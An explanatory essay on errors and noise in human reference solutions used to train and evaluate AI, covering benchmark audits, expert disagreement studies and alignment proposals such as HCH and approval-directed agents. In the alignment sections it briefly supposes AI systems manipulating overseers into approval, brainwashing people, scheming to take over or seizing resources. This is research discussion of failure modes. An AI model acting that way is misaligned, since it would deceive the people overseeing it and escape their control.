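# How reliable human solutions are as targets for AI imitation and comparison

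## What is a human reference solution, and in what ways can it be wrong?

A reference solution is an answer or piece of work, made by a person, that an artificial intelligence (AI) system should imitate or match, or that developers compare the system's work against. Developers often need an example of a task done well, and they usually get one by having a skilled person do the task. For example, a programmer might fix a bug, a doctor might outline a tumour on a scan, or an accountant might work out what a household owes in tax.

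Skilled people make mistakes, and two of them given the same task will often produce different work. Reference solutions therefore contain errors, and how much harm those errors do depends on where they come from and what the solution is used for.

### Three uses of a reference

Developers can train a language model by adjusting it until it reproduces answers that experts wrote. Those answers are the target the model imitates. If they contain mistakes, a model that imitates them faithfully will learn the mistakes too, as an apprentice baker would learn to underbake from a master who underbakes.

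An AI system can match or beat a human standard without copying how people work. In AI testing, this standard is often a human baseline, the measured performance of people on a task, which testers use to interpret the system's score. A baseline means little unless readers know who the people were, so *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models in chemistry and biology, asks developers to state how many people took part, their qualifications, how the testers recruited them and what resources they could use.

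When a homeowner tells a house-sitter "if anything comes up, do what I would do", the owner's decision defines correct behaviour. If the owner would have called a bad plumber, then calling the bad plumber is correct, and there is no outside standard for judging it wrong. Several proposals in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, give this role to one human deliberator. A test's answer key plays the same role on a smaller scale.

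The same human solution can end up serving several of these uses without anyone intending it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a coding test that pairs real bug reports with the fixes programmers wrote at the time. An AI model is given the report and the old code, and its own fix must pass the automatic checks that came with the programmer's fix. OpenAI had engineers review 138 problems that one of its models did not solve consistently. In 35.5% of them, the checks enforced particular implementation details and so failed many working solutions. That figure is not an estimate for all 500 problems in the test, because the reviewed problems were not a random sample. In one problem, the checks required a function called "get_annotation", which the problem description never mentions. The checks had turned one programmer's fix from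 a standard to match into a definition of correctness. The fixes had also become something to imitate, since every leading model OpenAI tested could reproduce some of the original fixes or problem texts from its training data.

### Wrong answers in the key

An answer key can be wrong even when written rules determine the correct answer. Xiao and Cai (2026), in *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, audited nine public benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) that require an AI system to apply written rules to a case. In one of them, RuleArena Tax, the tax form tells the filer to subtract one line from another and enter zero if the result is zero or less. The program that produced the reference answers omitted the second step. In one case it carried forward −1,090 instead of zero, so the reference answer was a $387 refund, while the corrected calculation gives a $703 tax bill. An AI system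 that followed the form got no credit. Adding the missing step changed 27 of the 300 reference answers.

Broader audits find error rates of the same order. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on an Arabic-centred AI model, describes a review of every item in 15 benchmark sets that at least one of several strong models had missed. The developers threw out 5.3% of the 69,168 items, ranging from 0.6% to 18.2% by benchmark. Some of these items had a faulty question or answer options, so the share with a wrong reference answer is smaller. But the review would not have caught a wrong reference answer that all the models also gave. The report also cites Northcutt and colleagues (2021), who estimate that on average at least 3.3% of labels are wrong across ten standard test sets.

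### Bias and three kinds of noise

Anyone can check a tax program for a missing rule by comparing it with the form. Much expert work can't be checked this way, and the most useful vocabulary for its errors comes from the psychology of judgment, particularly the 2021 book *Noise* by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein. The book treats a judgment as a measurement, with the human mind as the instrument. Like any instrument, a mind can give readings that are consistently too high or that scatter.

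*Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, an excerpt by Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, describes teams of five friends at a shooting arcade. The friends on each team share a rifle and fire one shot each. One team's shots all land close together, well away from the bull's-eye. That team is biased, and a spectator could predict roughly where its next shot would land. Bias, in this statistical sense, is the average error of a set of judgments, and averaging more judgments doesn't remove it. A team whose shots land all over the target is noisy. Noise is unwanted variation between judgments of the same case.

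*Precision in the Face of Noise* (Wahid, Fuller and Fuentes, 2024) explains bias and noise through the example of cancer doctors who outline tumours for radiation treatment. If every doctor in a department draws the outline too small in the same place, the department has a bias. If one doctor draws larger outlines than a colleague on scan after scan, the difference in their average judgment is level noise. A doctor may also draw larger outlines for one type of tumour and smaller ones for another, in a way that colleagues do not. This is stable pattern noise, a person's lasting, individual way of reacting to particular kinds of case. The same doctor may also outline the same scan differently when tired or hurried, which is occasion noise.

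Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth (2021) don't accept the word "noise" for all of this. In *“Noise” and Social Judgment Theory*, they point out that what the book calls stable pattern noise is what their research tradition calls a judgment policy, the consistent part of how someone judges, which reflects that person's goals, values, training and experience. They argue that differences in policy are often grounds for honest disagreement. The arithmetic below holds under either name, but it counts every departure from the true value as error.

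### How the errors add up

The error in one judgment is a sum of four parts: the bias that everyone shares, the person's own level, the person's reaction to this kind of case, and the accident of the occasion. Some parts may be positive and others negative. To measure the overall error of a whole set of judgments, statisticians square each error and take the average, so that errors in opposite directions cannot cancel. The noise parts average out to zero and, by construction, do not rise and fall together, so all the cross-products disappear and only the squares remain:

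mean squared error = bias² + level² + pattern² + occasion²

Each noise term here is a standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, and "pattern" means only the stable part. Wahid and colleagues give the formula in two steps. Total error is bias² plus noise², and noise² is level² plus pattern², where pattern still includes occasion noise. Doherty and colleagues separate occasion noise from the stable pattern. If the shared error differs from case to case, the bias term becomes the average of the squared shared error.

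Suppose a large group of doctors estimates tumour volumes (the figures here are invented). On average they overestimate by 10 cubic centimetres, which is their bias. Their estimates also contain three kinds of noise. The standard deviation is 6 for differences between the doctors' personal averages, 8 for their individual reactions to kinds of tumour, and 5 for one doctor's repeated estimates of the same tumour. The mean squared error is then 100 + 36 + 64 + 25 = 225, and its square root, 15 cubic centimetres, is the typical error of a single estimate. Noise accounts for 125 of the 225, more than bias does, although no single kind of noise is as large as the bias.

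Averaging lowers this figure by an amount that depends on whose estimates go into the average.

| Estimates in the average | Mean squared error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| One estimate by one doctor | 100 + 36 + 64 + 25 = 225 | 15 |
| Two estimates by the same doctor | 100 + 36 + 64 + 12.5 = 212.5 | 14.6 |
| Very many estimates by the same doctor | 100 + 36 + 64 = 200 | 14.1 |
| One estimate each by two doctors | 100 + 62.5 = 162.5 | 12.7 |
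| One estimate each by ten doctors | 100 + 12.5 = 112.5 | 10.6 |
| One estimate each by very many doctors | 100 | 10 |

Asking one doctor the same question many times and averaging the answers removes only occasion noise. The average approaches that doctor's own considered answer, which may be excellent or dreadful. Across doctors, the typical error of such an average is 14.1. Averaging across many doctors removes all three kinds of noise but leaves the bias of 10 unchanged.

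A second doctor's estimate therefore reduces squared error five times as much as a second estimate from the first doctor. The real ratio may be higher. Hai-Jew's *Book review* (2023) of *Noise* quotes the psychologists Edward Vul and Harold Pashler, who found that asking yourself the same question twice gives about a tenth of the benefit of a second opinion, though waiting longer between guesses increases that benefit.

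The rows for several doctors assume the doctors estimate separately. When specialists discuss a patient together from the start, as hospital tumour boards often do, one member's error can spread to the rest. Wahid and colleagues suggest that members record their recommendations before the discussion.

### When several answers are acceptable

All of this assumes that there is a true value. A tumour has a true volume, even if nobody knows it exactly, but there is no true value for a prison sentence or the design of a computer program. The book says, in a passage that Hai-Jew quotes, that the error equation does not apply to such evaluative judgments. One can still measure how far people differ on them, but cannot treat the difference as error.

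For tests based on written rules, Xiao and Cai state that a single reference answer is justified when the rules and the facts of the case determine it, while tasks that leave room for discretion may have several acceptable answers. Error should then be measured as the distance to the nearest acceptable answer. For example, if any answer from 95 to 105 is acceptable and the reference is 96, an answer of 104 has no error, even though it differs from the reference by 8.

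Averaging is also no longer justified. Two walkers may choose good routes around opposite sides of a lake, but the average of their routes runs through the water.

A scorer that compares an AI system's answer with one stored answer can count acceptable answers as errors, and how often this happens varies a great deal with the kind of question. *What Does Your Short-Answer VQA Score Actually Measure?* (2026) examines tests in which AI models answer short questions about images. On one of them, ST-VQA, 28% to 48% of the answers that the official scorer counted as errors were acceptable when their meaning was checked separately. On a test about charts, the share was 0% to 4%.

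### Why one reference cannot show where its error comes from

Suppose a doctor in the example gives an estimate that is 13 too high. The parts of that error could be 10 + 6 − 8 + 5, 10 − 6 + 8 + 1, or many other combinations. Someone who knew the tumour's true volume could calculate the total error, but couldn't work out the four parts from it. Without the true volume, they couldn't calculate even the total. Kahneman tells Nesterak in *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’* that, more generally, nobody can identify noise in a particular judgment, because noise is a property of a collection of judgments.

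*Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making* (Dlugos, Mazwi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two men with the same chest pain who see the same doctor. The doctor sends one of them, a farmer, for an angiogram (an X-ray of the blood vessels), having once missed an important diagnosis in a farmer and referred farmers ever since. The clinic is running late, so the doctor tells the other man that he has strained a muscle. The referral comes from stable pattern noise and the hasty reassurance from occasion noise, but someone who read only the two medical records couldn't tell.

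A correct answer also doesn't prove that the work behind it is sound. In the example, a doctor whose error had parts of +10, −6, −8 and +5 would be off by only 1, because the parts mostly cancel. Xiao and Cai found a real instance in DeonticBench, a benchmark whose makers release reference programs for training as well as analysis. In one tax case, the program counts the taxpayer's father twice as a dependent and omits the taxpayer's own exemption. Each mistake changes the total by $2,000, so they cancel, and the scorer accepts the correct total of $4,000. An AI system trained on this program could learn both mistakes.

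Repeated attempts by the same person reveal occasion noise. In the example, one doctor's repeated estimates of one tumour would show a spread of 5, but not how far their centre is from the truth. Independent repetitions are hard to get because people who recognise a problem tend to repeat their earlier answer, as Hai-Jew notes from the book. Asking for the answer in a different form can work better. Contributors to the mathematics benchmark in *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) had to write out a full solution to each question they had set, and in several cases this exposed a mistake and changed the answer. Repetition does not reveal an error that recurs every time. When Xiao and Cai reran the code behind OpenExempt, a benchmark on which property a bankrupt person can keep, it returned the published values again, including those that conflicted with the benchmark's own final answers.

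When several people attempt one case, the spread of their answers shows the total noise, about 11.2 in the example, but doesn't separate its three kinds. If the same people attempt many cases, an investigator can compare their overall averages and separate out the level noise of 6. To divide the remaining 9.4 into a stable part of 8 and a passing part of 5, each person must also judge some cases more than once. Generalizability theory, a long-established statistical method for such data, estimates several sources of variation in a single analysis. *Reliability of health-related quality-of-life assessments made by older adults and significant others* applies it to ratings by two kinds of rater on three occasions.

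The method cannot make up for a study that collected the wrong data. *Examining rater and occasion influences in observational assessments* looked at ratings that students received in clinics and found that the scores depended mainly on who did the rating. Because different students had different raters, the investigators could not tell a harsh rater from one who had reacted badly to a particular student.

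None of these designs measures bias unless someone also knows the true values. An organisation can run what Kahneman calls a noise audit without knowing the right answer, by giving the same case to interchangeable members of staff. But if they all make the same mistake, their answers will agree and the audit will not detect it.

A noise audit needs separate labels from several people, but most makers of AI benchmarks do not publish them. Kejriwal, Santos and colleagues (2024) had to collect new labels for *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning* because most existing tests of everyday reasoning lacked them. Noise in the labels changed the estimated score of human test-takers by almost 10 percent in some cases, and that of ChatGPT by more than 4 percent.

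## Which alignment proposals tie an AI to what one person would do?

Between 2012 and 2018, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano developed several proposals in which one person's answer defines correct behaviour for an AI system, as the homeowner's does for the house-sitter. In some, the system copies the person. In others, it does what the person would approve of, or acts on the conclusion the person would reach after far more thought than anyone has time for. Benchmark makers who find noisy labels can collect more of them, but that remedy is unavailable when one person's answer defines what is correct.

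### Copying the user

The simplest proposal is the "copycat" in Christiano's *Against mimicry*, an AI system that predicts what its user would do in a situation and does it. A user can't be in the position of a robot arm, so Christiano imagines the user operating the arm by remote control, with the same kinds of commands that the system would send. The system learns to predict those commands from its own sensor readings, even if the user can see things that the sensors miss. In the simplest version, the user works alone for as long as the task takes.

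The appeal is safety, since a copycat, in Christiano's phrase, "never does anything you wouldn't do". A developer who tells a system to maximise a company's profit has to forbid fraud, bribery and any other misconduct that turns out to be profitable. A system that copies an honest bookkeeper doesn't need such a list. Christiano's own example is that a copycat won't scheme to take over the world unless its user would. He also expects systems tied to a person in this way to tolerate some errors in their model of that person. Even a system with a very rough idea of what people are like could predict that its user would not choose to be killed.

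An AI that faithfully copies its user also copies the user's mistakes. Christiano considers the problem that the user may be bad at the task. For example, people who steer a robot by hand are clumsier than ordinary control software. He proposes imitating a person who has an AI assistant. One system learns basic motions such as gripping and lifting, the person uses it to do a bigger job, and a second system learns the bigger job from the person's example. This addresses clumsiness but helps less with poor judgment, because the person still decides what the assistant should do.

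Christiano nevertheless concluded that the copycat is seriously flawed. A machine usually cannot reproduce a person's behaviour exactly, and its closest imitation may be useless, as his example of a block-stacking robot shows. Training a system to imitate someone therefore doesn't guarantee that it will avoid what that person would avoid. Plain imitation still has defenders. The forum post *Just Imitate Humans?*, for example, proposes copying a group of people in a house rather than one user.

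### Acting on a person's approval

Christiano's approval-directed agents make use of the fact that people can often judge work they couldn't do themselves. For each action it could take, the agent estimates the rating a particular person would give "if he considered it at length", and takes the action with the highest expected rating. In an example from *My confusions with Paul's agenda*, a user asks for a plane ticket to Austin, and the agent estimates what the user would approve of even when deciding how much computing power to use on the search.

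Unlike a chess program whose goal is to win, Arthur plays moves that Hugh would think good. A move has to look good to both of them, so Arthur plays only as well as the weaker of the two. If Hugh would overrate an early queen attack even after long thought, Arthur will attack early.

Hugh's ratings can also mislead Arthur even when Hugh is always right about which action is best. In Christiano's example, Arthur must decide whether to drive across a bridge. He puts the chance of collapse at 1% and believes that Hugh knows for certain whether the bridge will hold. If Hugh always rates the best action 1 and everything else 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour has 0.01, so Arthur crosses despite the 1% risk of disaster. Suppose instead, using invented figures, that Hugh rates a safe crossing 1, a detour 0.995 and a collapse 0. The detour then has the higher expected rating,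 0.995 against 0.99, so Arthur takes it. Hugh prefers the same actions as before, but his ratings now reflect how much worse a collapse is than a detour.

Christiano expects the scheme's failures to be mild. If Hugh were apathetic and rated actions carelessly, Arthur would do careless work but would not pursue a hostile aim of its own. Critics point to a worse possible failure, in which a system searches through enough long plans to find one whose description talks Hugh into approving it. One answer is to have Hugh rate single steps instead of whole plans, and to keep him smarter than whatever process proposes them. A person of fixed ability can't stay ahead of an improving system, so Christiano suggests improving the overseer alongside the agent, with each overseer approving the next.

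### Working out where a person's thinking would end

Hugh's approval "at length" leaves open what a person would conclude with much more time. Christiano (2012) tried to define this precisely in *A formalization of indirect normativity*. Indirect normativity is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's name for describing how to find out what is good instead of stating what is good.

*Superintelligence 21*, part of a reading guide to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, summarises the proposal that an AI system should value whatever one virtual human would report as his values, given a large amount of computing power, the ability to make virtual copies of himself and no deadline. The virtual human is the simplest mathematical system that fits detailed recordings of a real person. The AI system has to pursue the values he eventually settles on, but it doesn't have to copy his behaviour or win his approval.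 It also doesn't have to run the simulation if it can work out the likely result by reasoning, much as a spectator can predict that a grandmaster will beat a beginner without working out the moves.

Christiano claimed only that, to his knowledge, this was the first precisely specified goal that would not obviously lead to terrible results. He did not consider it an adequate solution. One reader soon pointed out that a village fool would fail, and asked how anyone could know that a reasonably intelligent person would not. Another worried that an AI system might seize enormous resources to compute the answer.

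### HCH

Christiano's *Implementing our considered judgment* shortens the person's thinking time to "a few days" and adds a different kind of help, an oracle that immediately answers any further question. The oracle gives the answer the person would have reached after spending the same few days on that question with the same oracle. The person may also use a computer, run experiments or talk to friends.

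In symbols, J is the oracle and Rᴶ is the set of answers that the person gives with its help. The oracle represents the person's considered judgment when

J = Rᴶ

that is, when consulting the oracle and thinking again would change none of the answers.

In chess, for example, this can produce answers well beyond the person's own ability. To find out whether White can force a win, the person lists White's possible moves and asks the oracle about the position after each one. Each question in effect hands the position to another copy of the person, who does the same for Black's replies, and so on down to positions where the game is over. This works even if the person is bad at chess, because each copy only has to know the rules and how to break up the question.

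*Humans consulting HCH* introduced the name HCH for a setup in which a person answers questions with help from a machine that perfectly imitates that person answering questions with the machine's help. Christiano called it the best precise model he had of "a human's enlightened judgment", though a problematic one.

One problem is that the definition doesn't always pick out a single set of answers. If each copy passes the question on unchanged, no copy ever works on it. If questions can lead back to themselves, several different oracles may satisfy the equation, and some could be dreadful. Christiano imagines an answer that spreads like a virus by leading whoever reads it to give the same answer to the next question. He thinks very careful checking could catch such cases, and would otherwise restrict the person to chains of questions that are sure to end.

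Another problem is that the result depends on how capable the person is. A four-year-old with this oracle would still have foolish views on political economy, because the child wouldn't know what to ask. Christiano thinks adults are probably past some threshold, since they know to ask things like how they should approach a question, but he admits that there may be no such threshold. In that case, our considered judgment might be wiser than we are and still be wrong.

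Christiano's proposal ties the AI to what one person would do during one specific period of a few days. The person and the surroundings are the same every time, and only the question changes. If the person has a headache that week, every copy has it. Occasion noise, which would average out over a real person's good and bad weeks, can therefore become an error that all the copies share.

Other researchers have described versions of HCH in which the person follows a manual that a team of safety researchers wrote in advance on how to split up questions. These versions tie the AI mostly to the team's judgment. The person's own judgment matters where the manual gives no guidance or a question contains a mistake that the team did not foresee.

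### Is HCH the same as thinking for a very long time?

Supporters often explain HCH as a stand-in for one person who thinks for thousands of years. Suppose someone wants to buy a house and would consider hundreds of cities. With unlimited time, the buyer could visit every neighbourhood and check its safety, prices and walkability. The buyer could instead split the work among many clones. One clone would check each feature of each neighbourhood, others would combine the findings, and others would compare neighbourhoods in pairs until one was left. The clones would finish much sooner and, if all went well, choose the same house.

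The amount of thinking is certainly comparable. If a tree has ten levels, and each person has one day and asks ten questions of the level below, it contains 1 + 10 + 100 + … + 10⁹ = 1,111,111,111 people, who together have about three million years to think. In an online discussion of HCH, one participant guessed that a tree of roughly this size could get from no knowledge of calculus to general relativity. Another replied that a day isn't long enough to become fluent in calculus.

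The two sides disagree about whether hard problems can be split into pieces that each fit into one short session. A person who studied physics for years would build on what they had already learned. A copy in the tree starts afresh, and knows only what the person knew at the outset and what the questions and answers contain. House-hunting is easy to split up this way, but inventing a new concept may not be.

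In a later exchange with defenders of the comparison, including Christiano and the researcher Ajeya Cotra, a sceptic saw no reason to expect HCH to resemble one person thinking for a long time. The defenders replied that the comparison holds if all goes well, but conceded that nobody knows whether it will. They also noted that people tend to assume a person who thinks for 10,000 years will keep their good intentions, which nobody can assume of HCH. One defender said the safety argument needs only the weaker claim that a large team of non-expert copies could together be as capable as an expert. The sceptic found this more sensible, but still denied that HCH has the same structure as one person thinking for a long time.

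The researcher Steven Byrnes raises a related difficulty in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026). People who think about something for years keep learning as they go, and Byrnes argues that a model can't pick up this ability by imitating them. If an AI system does keep learning, he argues, the learning comes from the code that keeps gathering data and retraining it. If Byrnes is right, a system trained to imitate a person can't substitute for that person's years of thought, even if it copies a single day's work well.

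### Iterated amplification

Nobody can build HCH, because it needs an unlimited supply of copies of one person, but a trained model can take the copies' place. Christiano suggested several ways to do this. In one, the model predicts what the person would say after consulting the model. In another, the model is trained to earn a high score from a person who can consult it. He was unsure whether either would stay faithful to the person's judgment, because a more guarded person makes the system safer but less capable.

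OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), by Christiano and Dario Amodei, describes a way to train such a model in stages. Call the person H. A first model, A₀, learns from H's examples to do very small tasks. H then takes on somewhat larger tasks by splitting them into small ones for A₀ and combining the results. A second model, A₁, learns to produce the combined results directly, without H. H can then use A₁ on still larger tasks, and so on:

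Aₙ₊₁ imitates (H with help from Aₙ)

This turns Christiano's early reply about the clumsy user into a general method. For example, a person can't check the security of a whole computer network, but can split the job into checking for attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers and combinations of the two. After enough splitting, someone only has to say whether one line of a log file looks suspicious. The method assumes that the person can both split the tasks and do the smallest pieces. Mistakes in either can enter the next model's training data, and Christiano proposed a separate step, reliability amplification, to keep them from building up.

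OpenAI tested the method on five toy problems, such as finding the shortest path between two points in a network. These problems can be solved in small steps, like joining two short paths into a longer one. The models learned to solve them about as well as models trained directly on the correct answers. But simple algorithms supplied the small steps instead of people, so the experiments did not test how well the method works with a person who is tired, biased or confused.

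### What exists, and what survives in recent work

Of these proposals, only iterated amplification has been tested directly. Copying and approval do resemble common training methods. OpenAI noted in 2018 that developers often train systems by having people do a task or judge the system's attempts. Those systems usually learn from quick work by many people rather than from one person's considered view.

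| Proposal | Time the person has | Help the person has | What the AI system does | What exists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copycat | As long as the task takes | None, or an AI assistant | Imitates the person | Imperfect imitation of people |
| Approval-directed agent | "At length", with no set limit | Stronger overseers as the agent improves | Takes the action the person would rate highest | Training on quick human ratings |
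| Indirect normativity | No limit | Vast computing power and copies of the person | Pursues the values the person would settle on | A thought experiment |
| HCH | A few days in its forerunner | Answers from copies of the person | Answers as the person and copies would together | A thought experiment |
| Iterated amplification | Enough for one piece of the task | Earlier versions of the AI system | Imitates the person with that help | Tests on five toy problems, without people |

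Byrnes (2026), in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, rejects iterated amplification as a dead end and points readers to earlier criticism by Eliezer Yudkowsky and John Wentworth. He thinks systems built this way would never be powerful enough to matter much. One commenter replied that the AI model GPT-5.4 Pro had solved an open problem in mathematics, so arguments of this kind may also rule out things AI has already done. The example is not decisive, because models like that one learn by trial and error as well as by imitation.

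Byrnes wants to save approval-direction. He starts from the researcher Abram Demski's point that a system seeking a person's future approval has a reason to brainwash them, while a system that judges each plan by what the person thinks now will reject brainwashing, because the person now finds it appalling. But no human could inspect the billions of plans that such a system would consider. The system would need a learned stand-in for the person, and the stand-in's judgments might drift away from the person's. The stand-in would also be limited to the person's knowledge, so it could not judge a plan that relied on physics the person had never heard of.

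Byrnes looks to human pride for a possible approach. Suppose Alex admires Hugh, who values honesty. Alex would love to have Hugh's praise but doesn't want to win it by lying, because Alex imagines Hugh disapproving as soon as the thought of lying comes up. The admired figure could even be long dead or a cartoon character. A physicist may try to live up to a cartoon character's example without expecting the character to check equations. If an AI system worked this way, the person it was tied to would supply standards of conduct rather than answers, so that person's technical mistakes would matter less.

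A commenter objected that nothing would correct the imagined approval if it drifted from what is good. Byrnes replied that he has no plan yet for building such a system, and that he studies pride to learn how a brain can be motivated this way.

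## How far do experts differ from each other, and from themselves, on the same case?

If an AI system copies one professional's answer, the result depends on which professional the developers ask and on what day. Studies in insurance, criminal justice, medicine and software have measured how much professionals' answers vary.

### Pricing the same insurance policy

Two of the three people who wrote the book *Noise* ran the best-known audit of this kind at an insurance company. *How noisy is your company*, in strategy+business, reports that underwriters, who set the price of a policy, differed by a median of 55% on identical policies. Claims adjusters, who decide what the company pays out, differed by 43% on identical claims. The same researchers also asked 828 senior executives in various industries how much variation they expected in expert judgments, and the median answer was 10%.

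Each percentage is the gap between two people's figures divided by their average. If two quotes average $1,000, a 10% difference means quotes of $950 and $1,050, and a 55% difference means $725 and $1,275. Whatever the right price is, at least one quote in the second pair is off by $275 or more.

Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues ran two such audits at financial firms, described in their 2016 article *Noise*, which preceded the book. Managers wrote realistic case files, and about 70 professionals at one firm and 50 at the other spent half a day putting a dollar value on two to four cases each. Everyone at a firm did this on the same day so that nobody could pass on details, and the organisers did not say they were studying consistency. Executives had predicted that valuations of the same case would differ by 5% to 10%. The actual averages were 48% and 60%, and the smallest difference for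 any case was 34%.

### Sentencing the same offender

An insurer's customers can reasonably expect the same quote from any underwriter, but it is less obvious that every judge should give the same sentence in the same case.

In late 1979, interviewers asked 264 US federal judges to sentence 16 invented offenders. Each offender was a bank robber or a fraudster, described by seven facts such as age, criminal record and plea. *Sentence Decisionmaking* (Clancy, Bartolomeo and colleagues, 1981) analysed the answers of 208 judges. The average prison term was seven years. Next Big Idea Club's summary of the book *Noise* gives the average gap between two randomly chosen judges as 3.5 years.

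Clancy and colleagues broke down the variation in prison terms by source. The facts of the case explained 45% of it. Another 21% came from some judges being harsher overall than others (level noise), and 22.8% came from judges weighing particular facts differently (pattern noise). For example, judges disagreed about how much worse robbery is than fraud. Together, these two differences between judges explained about as much of the variation as the facts of the case did. The 16 cases were deliberately extreme, with offenders who had either no record or a dozen arrests, so the judges' share would probably be larger among more similar cases.

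Much of this disagreement was about what punishment is for. In most of the 16 cases, no single goal had the support of a majority of the judges. Where the choice of goal clearly affected the prison term, judges who wanted to keep the offender off the streets usually gave the longest terms, and those who hoped for rehabilitation gave the shortest. Judges who called themselves liberal gave less prison time on average than conservatives. Some of this noise is therefore the honest disagreement that Doherty and colleagues describe, and a developer who uses one judge's sentences as reference solutions also adopts that judge's values.

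A judge who knows that nobody will go to prison may not think very hard about an invented offender. Clancy and colleagues warned readers not to treat their figures as precise measures of real sentencing. Andrzej Uhl, a doctoral student in criminology, calls answers about invented cases "cheap talk", according to the Cambridge Institute of Criminology. He and Justin Pickett found a setting where a careless answer has consequences for the judge, an exam for early-career judges in Poland. Every candidate sentences the same defendant from a court file of over 100 pages. Candidates have 390 minutes, must justify the sentence at length, and know that the result affects their careers.

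In *Noise in judicial decision-making*, Uhl and Pickett (2025) compared the judgments of 232 exam candidates and found wide differences. For one offender, according to the Cambridge institute's figures, 54% of candidates chose a suspended prison sentence, 30% community service, 9% actual prison and 5% a fine. Two candidates picked at random would have agreed on the type of sentence only about 39% of the time. Candidates who agreed on the type often disagreed on the amount, and prison terms ranged from a few months to several years. The candidates were newcomers, and experienced judges might agree more. But candidates who try to guess what the examiners want should, if anything, give more similar answers.

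Because a real defendant is normally sentenced by only one judge, researchers compare judges who receive similar caseloads. In *Measuring Interjudge Sentencing Disparity*, Anderson, Kling and Stith found that the average sentences of two typical US federal judges differed by about 17%, or 4.9 months, in 1986–87, before national sentencing guidelines took effect. TRAC, a research centre that analyses US government records, later found significant differences between the median sentences of judges in the same courthouse in three out of four federal district courts.

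The 17% is small next to the gap of 3.5 years on an average of seven, but it covers only level noise. It misses pattern noise, because a judge who is harsh on fraud and lenient on robbery can still have an ordinary average. Research on judges' votes described by BI Norwegian Business School (2026) shows pattern noise in real decisions. The judge who is stricter on average is often not the stricter one in a particular case. These reversals mostly cancel out over many cases, but they can still affect the outcome for an individual defendant.

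### Diagnosing the same biopsy

Values should matter less in diagnosis, where the question is what disease the patient has. Haggenmüller, Wies and colleagues (2025), in *Discordance, accuracy and reproducibility study of pathologists’ diagnosis of melanoma*, asked eight specialists with a median of 34 years' experience to classify 792 skin lesions from eight German hospitals. Working independently, the specialists classified each lesion as invasive melanoma, melanoma that had not yet spread below the skin's surface layer, an ordinary mole, or something else.

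All eight specialists agreed on 53.5% of the lesions, and at least five agreed on 90.9%. The vote counts imply that any two of them agreed more often than all eight did, about 80% of the time. Agreement was much lower for early, non-invasive melanoma. All eight agreed on only 10 of the 73 lesions that finally received that label. One specialist gave this diagnosis to 4.7% of all the lesions and another to 18.6%.

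The investigators wanted a correct label for every lesion, partly so that others could use the data to develop AI tools. For the 72 lesions without a majority, they used the most experienced specialist's diagnosis, which was invasive melanoma in 37 cases. That specialist diagnosed invasive melanoma more often, and non-invasive melanoma less often, than anyone else on the panel. An AI system trained on these labels would learn one person's threshold for calling a melanoma invasive in the hardest cases.

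The panel had less information than a hospital has. Each specialist saw a digital image of one slide with a standard stain, along with basic facts about the patient, and could not order further stains. Better procedures also seem to improve agreement. One hospital required two people to check every melanoma diagnosis and routinely used extra stains on suspicious lesions. Its original diagnoses matched the panel's 94.3% of the time, against 81% to 83% at the other hospitals with enough cases to compare.

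### When experts talk it over

Experts who disagree can share what they know and judge the case again. Ewen, Canessa and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the use of expert opinion in disease risk analysis*, tried this with seven wildlife health experts. The experts assessed a plan to release 20 young Guam kingfishers, a species extinct in the wild, on a remote Pacific atoll. They estimated, for example, how likely a bird was to arrive infected with West Nile virus and how many birds would die of it in the first year.

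Each expert read the same evidence summaries and gave a low estimate, a high estimate, a best guess and a level of confidence. The experts then saw one another's anonymous answers, discussed them online, and could revise their own. Their best guesses differed by an average of 94% for the disease with the least disagreement and 151% for the one with the most. These percentages use the same measure as the insurance audits, in which one estimate is nearly three times the other when they differ by 94%, and about seven times the other when they differ by 151%.

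After the experts discussed the 20 questions, their disagreement rose on nine, fell on seven and stayed the same on four. On the number of deaths from West Nile virus, it rose from 69% to 120%. Ewen and colleagues conclude that the experts probably had lasting differences in how they thought the diseases would behave, since discussion should have cleared up any misunderstanding about the wording. Formal training beforehand might have reduced the disagreement, but the researchers had not been able to provide it.

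Two experts who put a risk at 1% and 5% both think it unlikely, yet they differ by 133% on this measure, so the comparison with insurance prices is rough. Ewen and colleagues also point out that noise is not always error. When little is known about a disease in a particular bird, a wide spread of estimates may accurately reflect what the experts know, and a single expert's best guess would hide that uncertainty.

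### The same expert, months later

In the study *Concordance and Reproducibility of Melanoma Staging*, pathologists read the same glass slides twice. The readings were at least eight months apart, which made it harder for the pathologists to repeat an answer from memory.

Writers on noise often cite a 1974 paper by the psychologist Hillel Einhorn, in which pathologists rated the severity of the same biopsies twice. Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues give the correlation between the two sets of ratings as 0.61, while Collins, in *Noise*, a textbook chapter, gives 0.63. Identical ratings would give a correlation of 1. If the random variation on each occasion is independent and equally large, a correlation of 0.61 means that this variation, called occasion noise, makes up 39% of the variance in a single set of ratings.

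More recent figures show that how often pathologists agree with themselves depends heavily on the diagnosis. *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies* cites results for pathologists who saw the same breast biopsies again after six months. They repeated their own diagnosis for 92% of invasive cancers and 84% of cancers still confined to the milk ducts, but for only 53% of cases of benign tissue with abnormal-looking cells.

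Grimstad and Jørgensen, in *Inconsistency of Expert Judgment-based Estimates of Software Development Effort*, ran a similar test with programmers. They paid seven experienced software consultants to estimate the hours they would need for 60 small jobs, which were real change requests from users of a web-based database system. The consultants estimated 20 jobs in each of three sessions, about a month apart. Six of the jobs appeared twice, in different sessions, and the researchers assumed that nobody would recognise them among so many others.

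On average, the larger of a consultant's two estimates for the same job was 71% above the smaller. One consultant estimated 80 hours for a job and later estimated 30. Every consultant at least doubled or halved the estimate for one or more jobs. A few very large changes raised the average, and the median difference was 50%. (Collins mistakenly gives 71% as the median.) The insurance audits divided the difference by the average of the two figures, and by that measure the median is 40%. A consultant's two estimates therefore differed almost as much as two claims adjusters' figures, although programming and claims adjusting are too different for a close comparison.

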